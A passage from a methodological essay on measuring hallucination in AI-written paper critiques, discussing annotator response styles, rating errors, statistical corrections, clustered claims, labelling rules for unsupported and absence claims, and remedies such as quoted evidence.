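Adjudication can also impose one answer where two are reasonable. In *VeriTrail*, some disagreements came from annotators' errors, and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. Discussion has the same drawback, and it also makes the final label depend partly on who argues better. Every original rating is therefore worth publishing alongside the final label, so that readers can see, for instance, that a rate of 5% consists of a few claims that everyone rejected and many that divided the annotators.

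### Annotators who avoid the ends of the scale

The example so far has assumed that both annotators use a 1 equally often, but some people choose the ends of a scale readily and others hardly at all. Survey researchers call this difference response style. Suppose two annotators have the same opinion of all 200 claims and think 20 of them are wrong. One gives all 20 a 1, while the other gives the five worst a 1 and the other 15 a 2. The hallucination rate is 10% using the first annotator's ratings and 2.5% using the second's.

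In *TASTE* (2026), designers marked each AI-generated graphic as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. About 10% of the marks were "major", but the share ranged from 3% for one designer to 26% for another. *TASTE* attributes this to personal calibration rather than to disagreement about which images are severe failures. The range may be different for written critiques. Still, a study with a single annotator could report a rate almost nine times as high as another study just because it hired a different person.

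Replacing human raters with a model may also change the rate. *MAGIC* (2025) compared essay scores and found that Gemma 3 12B's scores clustered near the middle, while human graders used the whole range. A model that rated claims this way would give few 1s, which would make any critic look accurate. Gemma 3 12B is small and old, so newer models may behave differently.

Asking annotators to spread out their ratings is one possible remedy, but it is risky for measuring hallucination, because they may feel that they ought to give some 1s even when every claim is sound. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of AI-written stories, tells annotators to use the full range from 0 to 5 "when appropriate", which is reasonable for comparing stories. For measuring hallucination, it would be better to say exactly what kind of claim gets a 1 and add that there may be many such claims or none.

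Researchers can also have every annotator rate critiques from every model, so that a harsh annotator raises all the rates instead of making one model look worse. Reporting the combined share of 1s and 2s next to the share of 1s would show how much the result depends on the choice between those two ratings. In the example of the two styles, the combined share is 10% for both annotators.

### What rating errors do to a small rate

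Annotators also make plain mistakes, and these matter more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 6 of the 200 claims (3%) are hallucinations, and that an annotator gives 70% of the hallucinations a 1 but also mistakenly gives 3% of the sound claims a 1. On average, 4.2 of the 6 hallucinations and 5.8 of the 194 sound claims get a 1. The measured rate is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5%, and 58% of the claims rated 1 are sound.

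A 3% error rate on sound claims is quite good, and better than many of the annotators described earlier probably achieved. It still produces more false alarms than correct flags, because there are 32 times as many sound claims as hallucinations.

These error rates fit the worked example well. If two annotators made these mistakes independently, both would give a 1 to about 3 of the 200 claims, and each would give a 1 to about 7 more that the other didn't. In the example, those counts are 4 and 6. About 94% of the claims flagged by both would be real hallucinations, compared with only 18% of the claims flagged by just one. An adjudicator who judged every disputed claim correctly would bring the rate to 2.8%, close to the true 3%.

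A flag from only one rater isn't always a false alarm. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five AI judges looked for hallucinations in the answers of two dental-hygiene chatbots. They flagged between 3.5% and 39% of the answers, depending on the judge and the chatbot. The other judges confirmed 68% of the flags from GPT-6.1 Sol, which flagged the most, and 80% to 96% of the flags from each of the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol may be too suspicious, or it may notice errors that the others can't. Agreement between the judges can't settle this, so the researchers plan to have experts review these lone flags.

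The next table shows how the choice of rule changes the result for three annotators with the same error rates when 3% of claims are hallucinations.

| Rule | Hallucinations flagged | Sound claims flagged | Measured rate | Flagged claims that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator only | 70% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 58% |
| At least one of three | 97% | 8.7% | 11.4% | 74% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 10% |
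| All three | 34% | Almost none | 1.0% | Under 1% |

A majority vote works best here, catching more hallucinations than a single annotator with far fewer false alarms. Counting a claim as a hallucination if any annotator completely disagrees with it gives a rate nearly four times the true one, and the overestimate grows with each added annotator. Requiring unanimity misses more hallucinations as the group grows.

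The table is optimistic because it assumes annotators make independent mistakes, but some claims are hard for everyone. If a true claim depends on a technical meaning of "universal" that none of the three annotators knows, they may all reject it, and a majority vote won't correct the mistake. Real majorities therefore fall between the first and third rows.

### Correcting the rate

If the annotators' error rates are known, a formula can remove their average effect. Let θ be the true hallucination rate, $s$ the share of hallucinations that annotators flag and $c$ the share of sound claims that they pass. The measured rate is

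$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the hallucinations that annotators caught and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.0501 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.0201 and the denominator is 0.67, so the result is the true rate of 3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose calibration examples that narrows the interval. The mathematics is the same for human annotators.

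Measuring $s$ and $c$ is difficult. A researcher needs a calibration set of claims whose truth is already known, perhaps because experts checked them slowly or because someone planted the errors. For a small rate, $c$ matters most. If the annotators pass 96% of sound claims instead of 97%, the corrected rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. If they pass 98%, it rises to 4.4%, and if they pass only 94%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. Changing $s$ from 70% to 60% moves the estimate only from 3% to 3.5%. To know $c$ to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the researcher would need to test the annotators on about 1,100 sound claims, far more than the 200 in the study itself.

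A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the precision, the share of flags that are correct. In George and Stuhlmüller's check, only 66% of the claims that GPT-4 reported as unsupported were actually unsupported, so they guessed that the true hallucination rate was two thirds of the reported one. This removes false alarms but ignores missed hallucinations. In the worked example, multiplying the measured 5% by the 42% precision gives 2.1%, which is too low because the annotator missed 30% of the hallucinations. Dividing 2.1% by the 70% that the annotator caught gives the true rate of 3%.

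Missed hallucinations can outnumber false alarms, which makes the measured rate too low. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used an AI judge to check models' descriptions of their own behaviour. When the judge labelled a description hallucinated, it was right 80% to 84% of the time, but it found only 51% to 56% of the hallucinations. The true rate was therefore about 1.4 to 1.6 times the measured one. The study reports that its method roughly halves the hallucination rate, but after correction for the judge's errors, the cut is 23% to 41%.

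The correction can also make a hallucination rate less accurate. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested it on automatic checkers of factual consistency. They measured a checker's error rates on one language model's output and used them to correct the hallucination rates of five other models. On news summaries, the corrected rates were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the uncorrected rates. The correction helped on only one of four collections. It did worst when they calibrated on the model that hallucinated least, raising the average error on news summaries from 4.5 points to 65.6. That model produced too few hallucinations for them to measure reliably how many the checker caught.

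Godbole and Jia got better results by moving the checker's cut-off until the measured rate on one model matched the rate from human labels, then using that cut-off for the other models. This reduced the average error on all four collections. A study with human ratings could similarly count either only 1s or both 1s and 2s as hallucinations, depending on which gives a rate closer to the one experts find on a sample. A five-point scale has few possible cut-offs, so the match would be rough.

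Applying one critic's calibration to another can also distort a comparison between them. Suppose models A and B both hallucinate in 3% of their claims, but annotators wrongly reject 3% of A's sound claims and 5% of B's because B writes about more technical points. The measured rates are 5.0% for A and 7.0% for B. If the researcher calibrates on A and applies the same correction to both, the rates become 3.0% and 5.9%, which widens the false gap from about 2 percentage points to about 3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors of this kind grow in proportion to 1/J, where J is $s + c − 1$, the denominator of the formula, so sharing a calibration between models is riskier when annotators are less accurate.

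For most studies of critiques, adjudicating the disputed claims seems a better use of time than calibrating a correction. The correction formula adjusts only the total, while adjudication produces better labels for individual claims, which an author can use to decide which criticisms to ignore.

### Claims from the same critique

Even with perfect ratings, 200 claims are a small sample. If 10 are hallucinations, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. That calculation assumes the claims are independent, but claims in the same critique are often right or wrong for the same reason. A model that misunderstands how the sleep-app study measured sleep may make three false claims about it.

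A standard way to allow for this is to divide the number of claims by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of claims per critique and ρ measures how alike claims from the same critique are, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different critiques) to 1 (all true or all false). With eight claims per critique and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.4. The 200 claims then give as much information as about 83 independent claims, and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 12%.

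A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without an estimate of ρ. It draws 25 critiques at random from the 25 in the study, allowing repeats, calculates the hallucination rate, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval. The bootstrap has to draw whole critiques, because drawing single claims would ignore the correlation between claims in the same critique. If several critiques discuss the same paper, it should draw papers, each with all its critiques, because a confusing passage may mislead every critic. With only 25 critiques the interval will be approximate, and adding critiques would improve it more than adding claims from the same ones.

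Clustering also affects the share of critiques that contain at least one hallucination, which is closer to what McAleese and colleagues asked about with their fake-problem question. If 5% of claims are hallucinations and errors are independent, the share of eight-claim critiques with at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The same model can thus have a hallucination rate of 5% per claim and 34% per critique. With 16 claims per critique, the rate per critique would be 56%. That rate is usually lower if the errors cluster. For example, ten hallucinations among 25 critiques could all be in two critiques (8%) or in ten different ones (40%). An author who receives a single critique probably cares more about the rate per critique, but the rate per claim is fairer for comparing models that write critiques of different lengths.

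Rating errors grow in the same way. If the true rate is 3% per claim, about 22% of eight-claim critiques would contain a hallucination. The annotator in the example measures 5% per claim, which is two points too high, but the resulting 34% per critique is 12 points too high. Underestimates grow too. On the interview summaries from TofuEval, Godbole and Jia found that a GPT-4 checker underestimated the error rate by up to 12.9 points for single claims and by up to 29.8 points for whole summaries.

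## What the "completely disagree" count misses and what it wrongly includes

A count of "completely disagree" ratings can mismeasure hallucination even if every annotator follows the instructions, because some hallucinations deserve a milder rating and some claims that aren't hallucinations deserve "completely disagree". Adjudication and correction formulas deal with annotators' mistakes, so they don't fix this problem.

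### Hallucinations that don't get the lowest rating

Annotators tend to give a partly wrong claim a 2 or a 3, and studies treat such claims in opposite ways. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks AI-written clinical text against health records, has annotators mark a partly supported claim "Not Supported". *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has them label a partly inaccurate answer "no hallucination", though they also write down the inaccurate words. Counting only the lowest ratings is close to the *HalluScore* rule, so a critique with one wrong detail in every claim could have a hallucination rate of zero.

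Including the middle ratings would catch these claims, but people disagree most about the middle. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, three annotators judged how well the evidence supported 105 claims. One called 25% of the claims fully supported, another 42% and the third 69%, apparently because the strictest annotator wanted almost the same words in the evidence. When the researchers merged "supported" with "partially supported", all three agreed on 85.7% of the claims. That agreement is a weak reason to draw the line near the bottom of the scale, since each annotator put at least 88% of the claims in the merged class and this alone would make all three agree on about 81% by chance.

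The count can also miss claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a critique of the invented sleep-app paper says most participants were students. The paper mentions a university mailing list but not anyone's occupation. An annotator could reasonably give this claim a 3, even though the critic has presented a guess as a fact.

Such claims may be more common than contradicted ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* examined how models explained their answers to medical exam questions. In GPT-5.4-mini's explanations, 4.2% of the claims contradicted the reference material, and another 11.0% had no evidence for or against them in that material. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were 5.6% and 14.7%. For either model, counting only contradictions would catch just over a quarter of the claims in these two groups combined. Some of the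 claims without evidence may be true, since even a large collection of medical texts leaves things out.

### Errors that annotators don't notice

The most worrying false negatives are plain errors that annotators read and accept. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The chatbot had been prompted to insert an error in 140 of them. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 checked them separately. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then adjudicated 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

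The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834. An individual first annotator had caught only 21% of the errors when judged against the resulting labels, and 20% when judged against the fact-checkers' decisions. Judging from the published figures, a first annotator flagged about 10% of all sections, while about 40% contained an error according to the medical experts. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their judgements before seeing anyone else's comments.

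The 21% figure is probably too high as a measure of the factual errors the first annotators missed. Adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and bad citations, which the first annotators had no instructions to look for. Adjudicators also read the earlier comments, and the medical experts changed "no error" to "error" in 8% of their judgements after doing so. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. But hardly any of the sections that everyone had accepted went to adjudication, so some errors probably remain uncounted.

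Cecil and Freedman found a similar problem in MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and medical experts confirmed errors in 78% of them. Some of these errors fell outside what MedExpert set out to measure, so the 78% isn't an estimate of its annotators' mistakes, but others could have harmed a patient.

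High agreement doesn't rule out missed errors. The ordinary annotators in *STORYSUMM* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 but missed many of the errors that experts found. In one story, the narrator says of a woman, "Her heart was mine", and then cuts it out to eat it. The summary describes someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the annotators did not flag the error. Results also depend heavily on who does the checking. In a trial with simple yes/no labels, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers from Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%.

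### Sound claims that do get the lowest rating

Raters may reject a criticism because they disagree with its judgement, even if its premise is true, and the wording of a question can encourage this. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate AI feedback on short stories, many of which the researchers had damaged by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the story into another language and back. Their "correctness" question asked whether following the suggestion would improve the story. Writers want to know this, but a "no" could mean that the feedback misdescribed the story or that the rater liked the story as it was.

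Suggestions for undamaged stories averaged 0.63 out of 1 on this question, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for damaged ones. The models may have invented more faults in the good stories, but advice is also less likely to help a story that has few problems. If a study of critiques used this question, a critic could get more low ratings just by reviewing better papers. Alpha was 0.40 for correctness and 0.95 for whether the feedback was praise or a suggestion.

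Unclear claims are another source of false positives. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers to check 80 claims from AI-written research reports against the sources the reports cited. The researchers agreed with a model judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model judge rated the claim fully supported and the researcher did not. The researchers often found claims by one system, Elicit, confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without Elicit's claims.

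Some of the confusing claims were probably sound but badly worded. The model judge may also have accepted unsupported claims, and with only 80 claims, a few such errors could account for the whole gain. Still, a hallucination count should treat unclear and false claims differently, because an author can ask what an unclear comment means but has to refute a false one.

Annotators can also reject a true claim because they didn't find the passage that supports it. Half of the papers in the study by Kim and colleagues had at most two supplementary files, but one had 129, and the largest collection of code had 8,285 files. The experts spent an average of under ten minutes on each criticism, which is too little time to read that many files. They were also told to reject anything doubtful, which makes this mistake more likely.

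False positives were much rarer than misses in the data from Cecil and Freedman. The medical experts upheld 87% of the first annotators' flags, and the fact-checkers upheld 75%. But false claims were common in that data. If annotators had the same error rates on critiques in which only 3% of the claims were false, about three quarters of the claims they flagged would be sound.

### Repeating an error in order to report it

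A claim can mention something false without endorsing it. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier conclusion for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. An AI judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. When the agents could read one another's messages, the average hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, so the booking agent's mistake seemed to have spread to the others.

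Rodrigues then had three other AI judges separate the errors that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else, as in "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Let $H_A$ be the rate of asserted errors, $H_T$ the rate of attributed ones and $H_M$ their sum. The effect of sharing messages, on the new judges' labels, was

$$\Delta H_M = \Delta H_A + \Delta H_T = -0.0208 + 0.2204 = 0.1996$$

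The change in asserted errors was too small to distinguish from zero. Of 50 messages by the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and none adopted it. This result comes from ten trials with shared messages and has not yet been checked against human labels. Further trials gave small changes whose direction depended on how many judges had to agree. But most of the original increase clearly came from agents reporting a conflict, as a careful agent should.

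Critiques often restate a paper's claims in order to dispute them. Suppose a critic writes, "According to the abstract, the app adds two hours of sleep, but the results show ten minutes." If the extractor drops the first four words, annotators will see "The app adds two hours of sleep" and give it a 1. The paper's mistake would then count against the critic. Extraction instructions should therefore require phrases such as "according to the abstract" to stay in the claim.

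### Claims that something is missing

Annotators can misjudge a critique's claim that something is missing from the text. They may reject a true claim because no passage supports it, or accept a false one because they searched carelessly.

The guidelines in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* have a clear rule for this. A statement such as "the note does not mention X" is a claim about the source, so it is supported if X really is missing and contradicted if X is there. Annotators keep "not stated" for ordinary positive claims that the source doesn't cover. Applied to the sleep-app paper, the rule gives these labels:

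| Claim | What the paper contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The paper doesn't report the participants' ages." | No ages anywhere | Supported |
| "The paper never explains how it recruited participants." | An explanation in the appendix | Contradicted |
| "Most participants were students." | A mention of the mailing list, nothing about occupations | Not stated |

Critiques need two additions to this rule. One is a list of what counts as the source, since an annotator who has only the main text will mark the second claim as supported. The other is an instruction to treat claims with words such as "adequately" as judgements rather than absence claims. "The paper doesn't adequately explain its recruitment" could be a fair comment even if the appendix has a sentence on the subject.

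The measurement should count mistaken absence claims, because noticing missing information is an important and difficult part of a critic's job. Leaving absence claims out would only make the measurement easier. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

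### How the labelling rule changes the results

An experiment by Valjakka and colleagues shows how much the treatment of unsupported claims can change the measured hallucination rate. Their human annotator found hallucinations in 51% of the answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to 300 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of the same answers as hallucinated when prompted to count anything the reference answer didn't support, and 59% when prompted to count only contradictions and false details. The narrower definition raised its agreement with the annotator from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.62 and reduced false alarms from 144 to 40, but increased missed hallucinations from 0 to 17.

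The new prompt was also longer and more structured, so they tested whether that explained the improvement. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, adding structure to the strict prompt made no detectable difference, and shortening the other prompt did no harm. So the rule itself seems to explain the improvement. It had less effect with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, where the figure for the Mistral answers fell only from 54% to 52%.

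The difference would probably be smaller for critiques. These reference answers were short, so almost any added detail counted as unsupported, whereas a whole paper supports many more statements.

The ranking of the models was more stable than their hallucination rates. GPT-5.4's strict labels gave rates of 79% for Gemma-2-9B, 81% for Llama-3-8B and 99% for Mistral-7B. The human rates were lower, at 38%, 45% and 51% respectively, but ranked the models the same way. Under the strict rule, five of the seven judges matched the human ranking, and the two exceptions were small, old models.

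### The case for counting the lowest ratings

This stability is a good argument for the proxy. If annotators make the same kinds of mistakes on every critic's claims, the critic that hallucinates more will still tend to get more of the lowest ratings, so a developer choosing between two critics may not need to know either one's true hallucination rate.

The count also takes little work, because it uses one question and often ratings a study has already collected. Closer checking takes much longer. Annotators in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) spent an average of 6.5 minutes per fact deciding whether other evidence contradicted it. At that speed, one person would need nearly 22 hours to check 200 claims.

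Finally, counting only the lowest rating leaves out borderline cases. This is reasonable, because saying that a critic made something up is a serious charge to make about a claim that nobody rejected outright. Cecil and Freedman similarly defend incomplete hallucination benchmarks as "useful, though potentially conservative estimates of error rates" that still allow comparisons between systems. However, leaving out borderline claims doesn't make the count a lower limit on the hallucination rate, because it still includes unclear claims and unpopular judgements.

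### When the ranking fails

The ranking becomes unreliable when annotators' mistakes depend on which critic they are rating. Hwang and colleagues tested a benchmark that ranked Elicit second of six systems, while experts ranked it fifth. They suspect this was partly because they had reformatted every system's reports to look alike. Without Elicit, the rank correlation between the benchmark and the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.70. These rankings were of overall quality, but a critic with an unusual style could also get too many low ratings for hallucination.

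In Rodrigues's experiment, sharing messages increased the number of reported errors, so the judge's mistake affected one side of the comparison much more than the other. More data would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. A critic that often quotes the paper could be at a similar disadvantage.

Cautious wording can distort the ranking in the opposite direction. *HalluScore*'s guidelines count a wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty. This is fair, since the model hasn't presented the answer as fact. But if a study of critiques used the same rule, a critic could improve its rank by putting "it seems that" before every claim, without reading the paper any more carefully.

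Two critics can also differ in the kind of hallucination they produce. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash contradicted the reference material in 5.6% of its claims when working alone and 4.9% when several copies worked as a panel. The share of claims with no evidence for or against them rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The panel therefore looks slightly better if only contradictions count, but worse if both kinds do. The fall in contradictions is small enough to be due to chance, but a real difference of this kind would also reverse a ranking.

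Better models may make errors that are harder to see. *STORYSUMM* calls an unfaithful summary "hard" if one of the three annotators missed the error. Of the unfaithful summaries, 6 of the 15 from its older models were hard, compared with 15 of the 20 from its newer ones. All these models are now obsolete, and the numbers are small. But if the trend has continued, a newer critic could get fewer of the lowest ratings partly because annotators overlook more of its errors.

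Small differences between critics are unreliable. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts agreed on 73% of comparisons between a strong and a weak system, but on only 55% of comparisons between the two best.

### Separating premises from judgements

The simplest remedy is to ask raters separately whether what the critic says about the paper is true and whether the criticism is fair. A criticism that rests on a true premise but makes a judgement raters disagree with would then get a high rating on the first question and a low one on the second, and only the first would count towards the hallucination rate. Rebuilding the critic's whole argument, as *ReviewScore* does, is more thorough but takes more work.

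There is some evidence that people answer specific questions differently from general ones. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' judgements with a model's scores for how fully each report covered its topic. The experts' overall preference rankings matched these scores in about 25% of comparisons, while their direct ratings of coverage matched in about 60%. This shows that an overall rating is a poor substitute for specific ones, though it doesn't prove that the specific ratings were more accurate, since the standard was a model's score. Evaluating three reports took 90 minutes with the specific questions and 45 to 50 minutes without them.

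Separate questions don't help with errors that annotators overlook. They also need a third option for unclear claims, or annotators will have to call a claim false when they can't follow it.

### Adding a "not stated" option

A "not stated" option keeps unsupported claims out of the middle of the scale, where they would mix with half-right claims. It works only if the other labels are equally clear. *VeriFact* has a separate "Not Addressed" label, but its "Not Supported" label covers both partly supported and contradicted claims, so nobody can count the contradictions separately.

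Raters can still disagree when they have a "not stated" option. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, two of the researchers labeled claims as supported, contradicted or not stated. They agreed on 64% of the claims in each of two tests, with kappas of 0.41 and 0.44, despite detailed guidelines and the rule for absence claims. It seems hard even for the people who wrote the instructions to decide whether a source implies something or just doesn't mention it.

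The label is more useful as a reason to check further. In a pilot, the same researchers searched medical textbooks and reference articles for evidence on 336 claims that the exam explanations had left open, and settled 68% of them. Annotators could similarly look up the outside claims that a critic brings in, and report separately how many were false and how many they couldn't confirm.

### Asking for quoted evidence

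Annotators agree much more when they have the relevant evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims written by models, and reached a kappa of 0.85 using three labels. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators given verified answers and supporting evidence reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98.

These tasks are easier because someone has already found the evidence. A quotation can support a claim while another page of the same paper contradicts it, and annotators who see only the quotation will miss the contradiction. Annotators also agreed less on the lowest label than one would expect from the overall kappa. In *Verifiable by Construction*, one annotator gave that label to eight pairs and the other to seven, with only six pairs in common.

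For critiques, requiring annotators to quote the paper for every rating of 1 would help most. Annotators who dislike a judgement or can't follow a claim will usually find no passage that refutes it, so the requirement should remove many false positives. It works particularly well for false claims that the paper omits something, but invented details that the paper never mentions need the "not stated" label.

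A model can suggest where to look for errors that nobody suspected, which quotations won't reveal. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, GPT-5 caught 71% to 80% of the adjudicated errors, several times as many as an individual annotator. This is partly because GPT-5's flags helped decide which sections went to adjudication. Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose flags were not used this way, still caught 59% to 65%.

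Suggestions can mislead people, though. *STORYSUMM* describes a case in which GPT-4 listed three supposed errors in a summary. All three were wrong, but one convinced the annotators. It would therefore be safer for annotators to rate each claim before they see the model's suggestion, and to change a rating to 1 only if they can quote the passage that refutes the claim.
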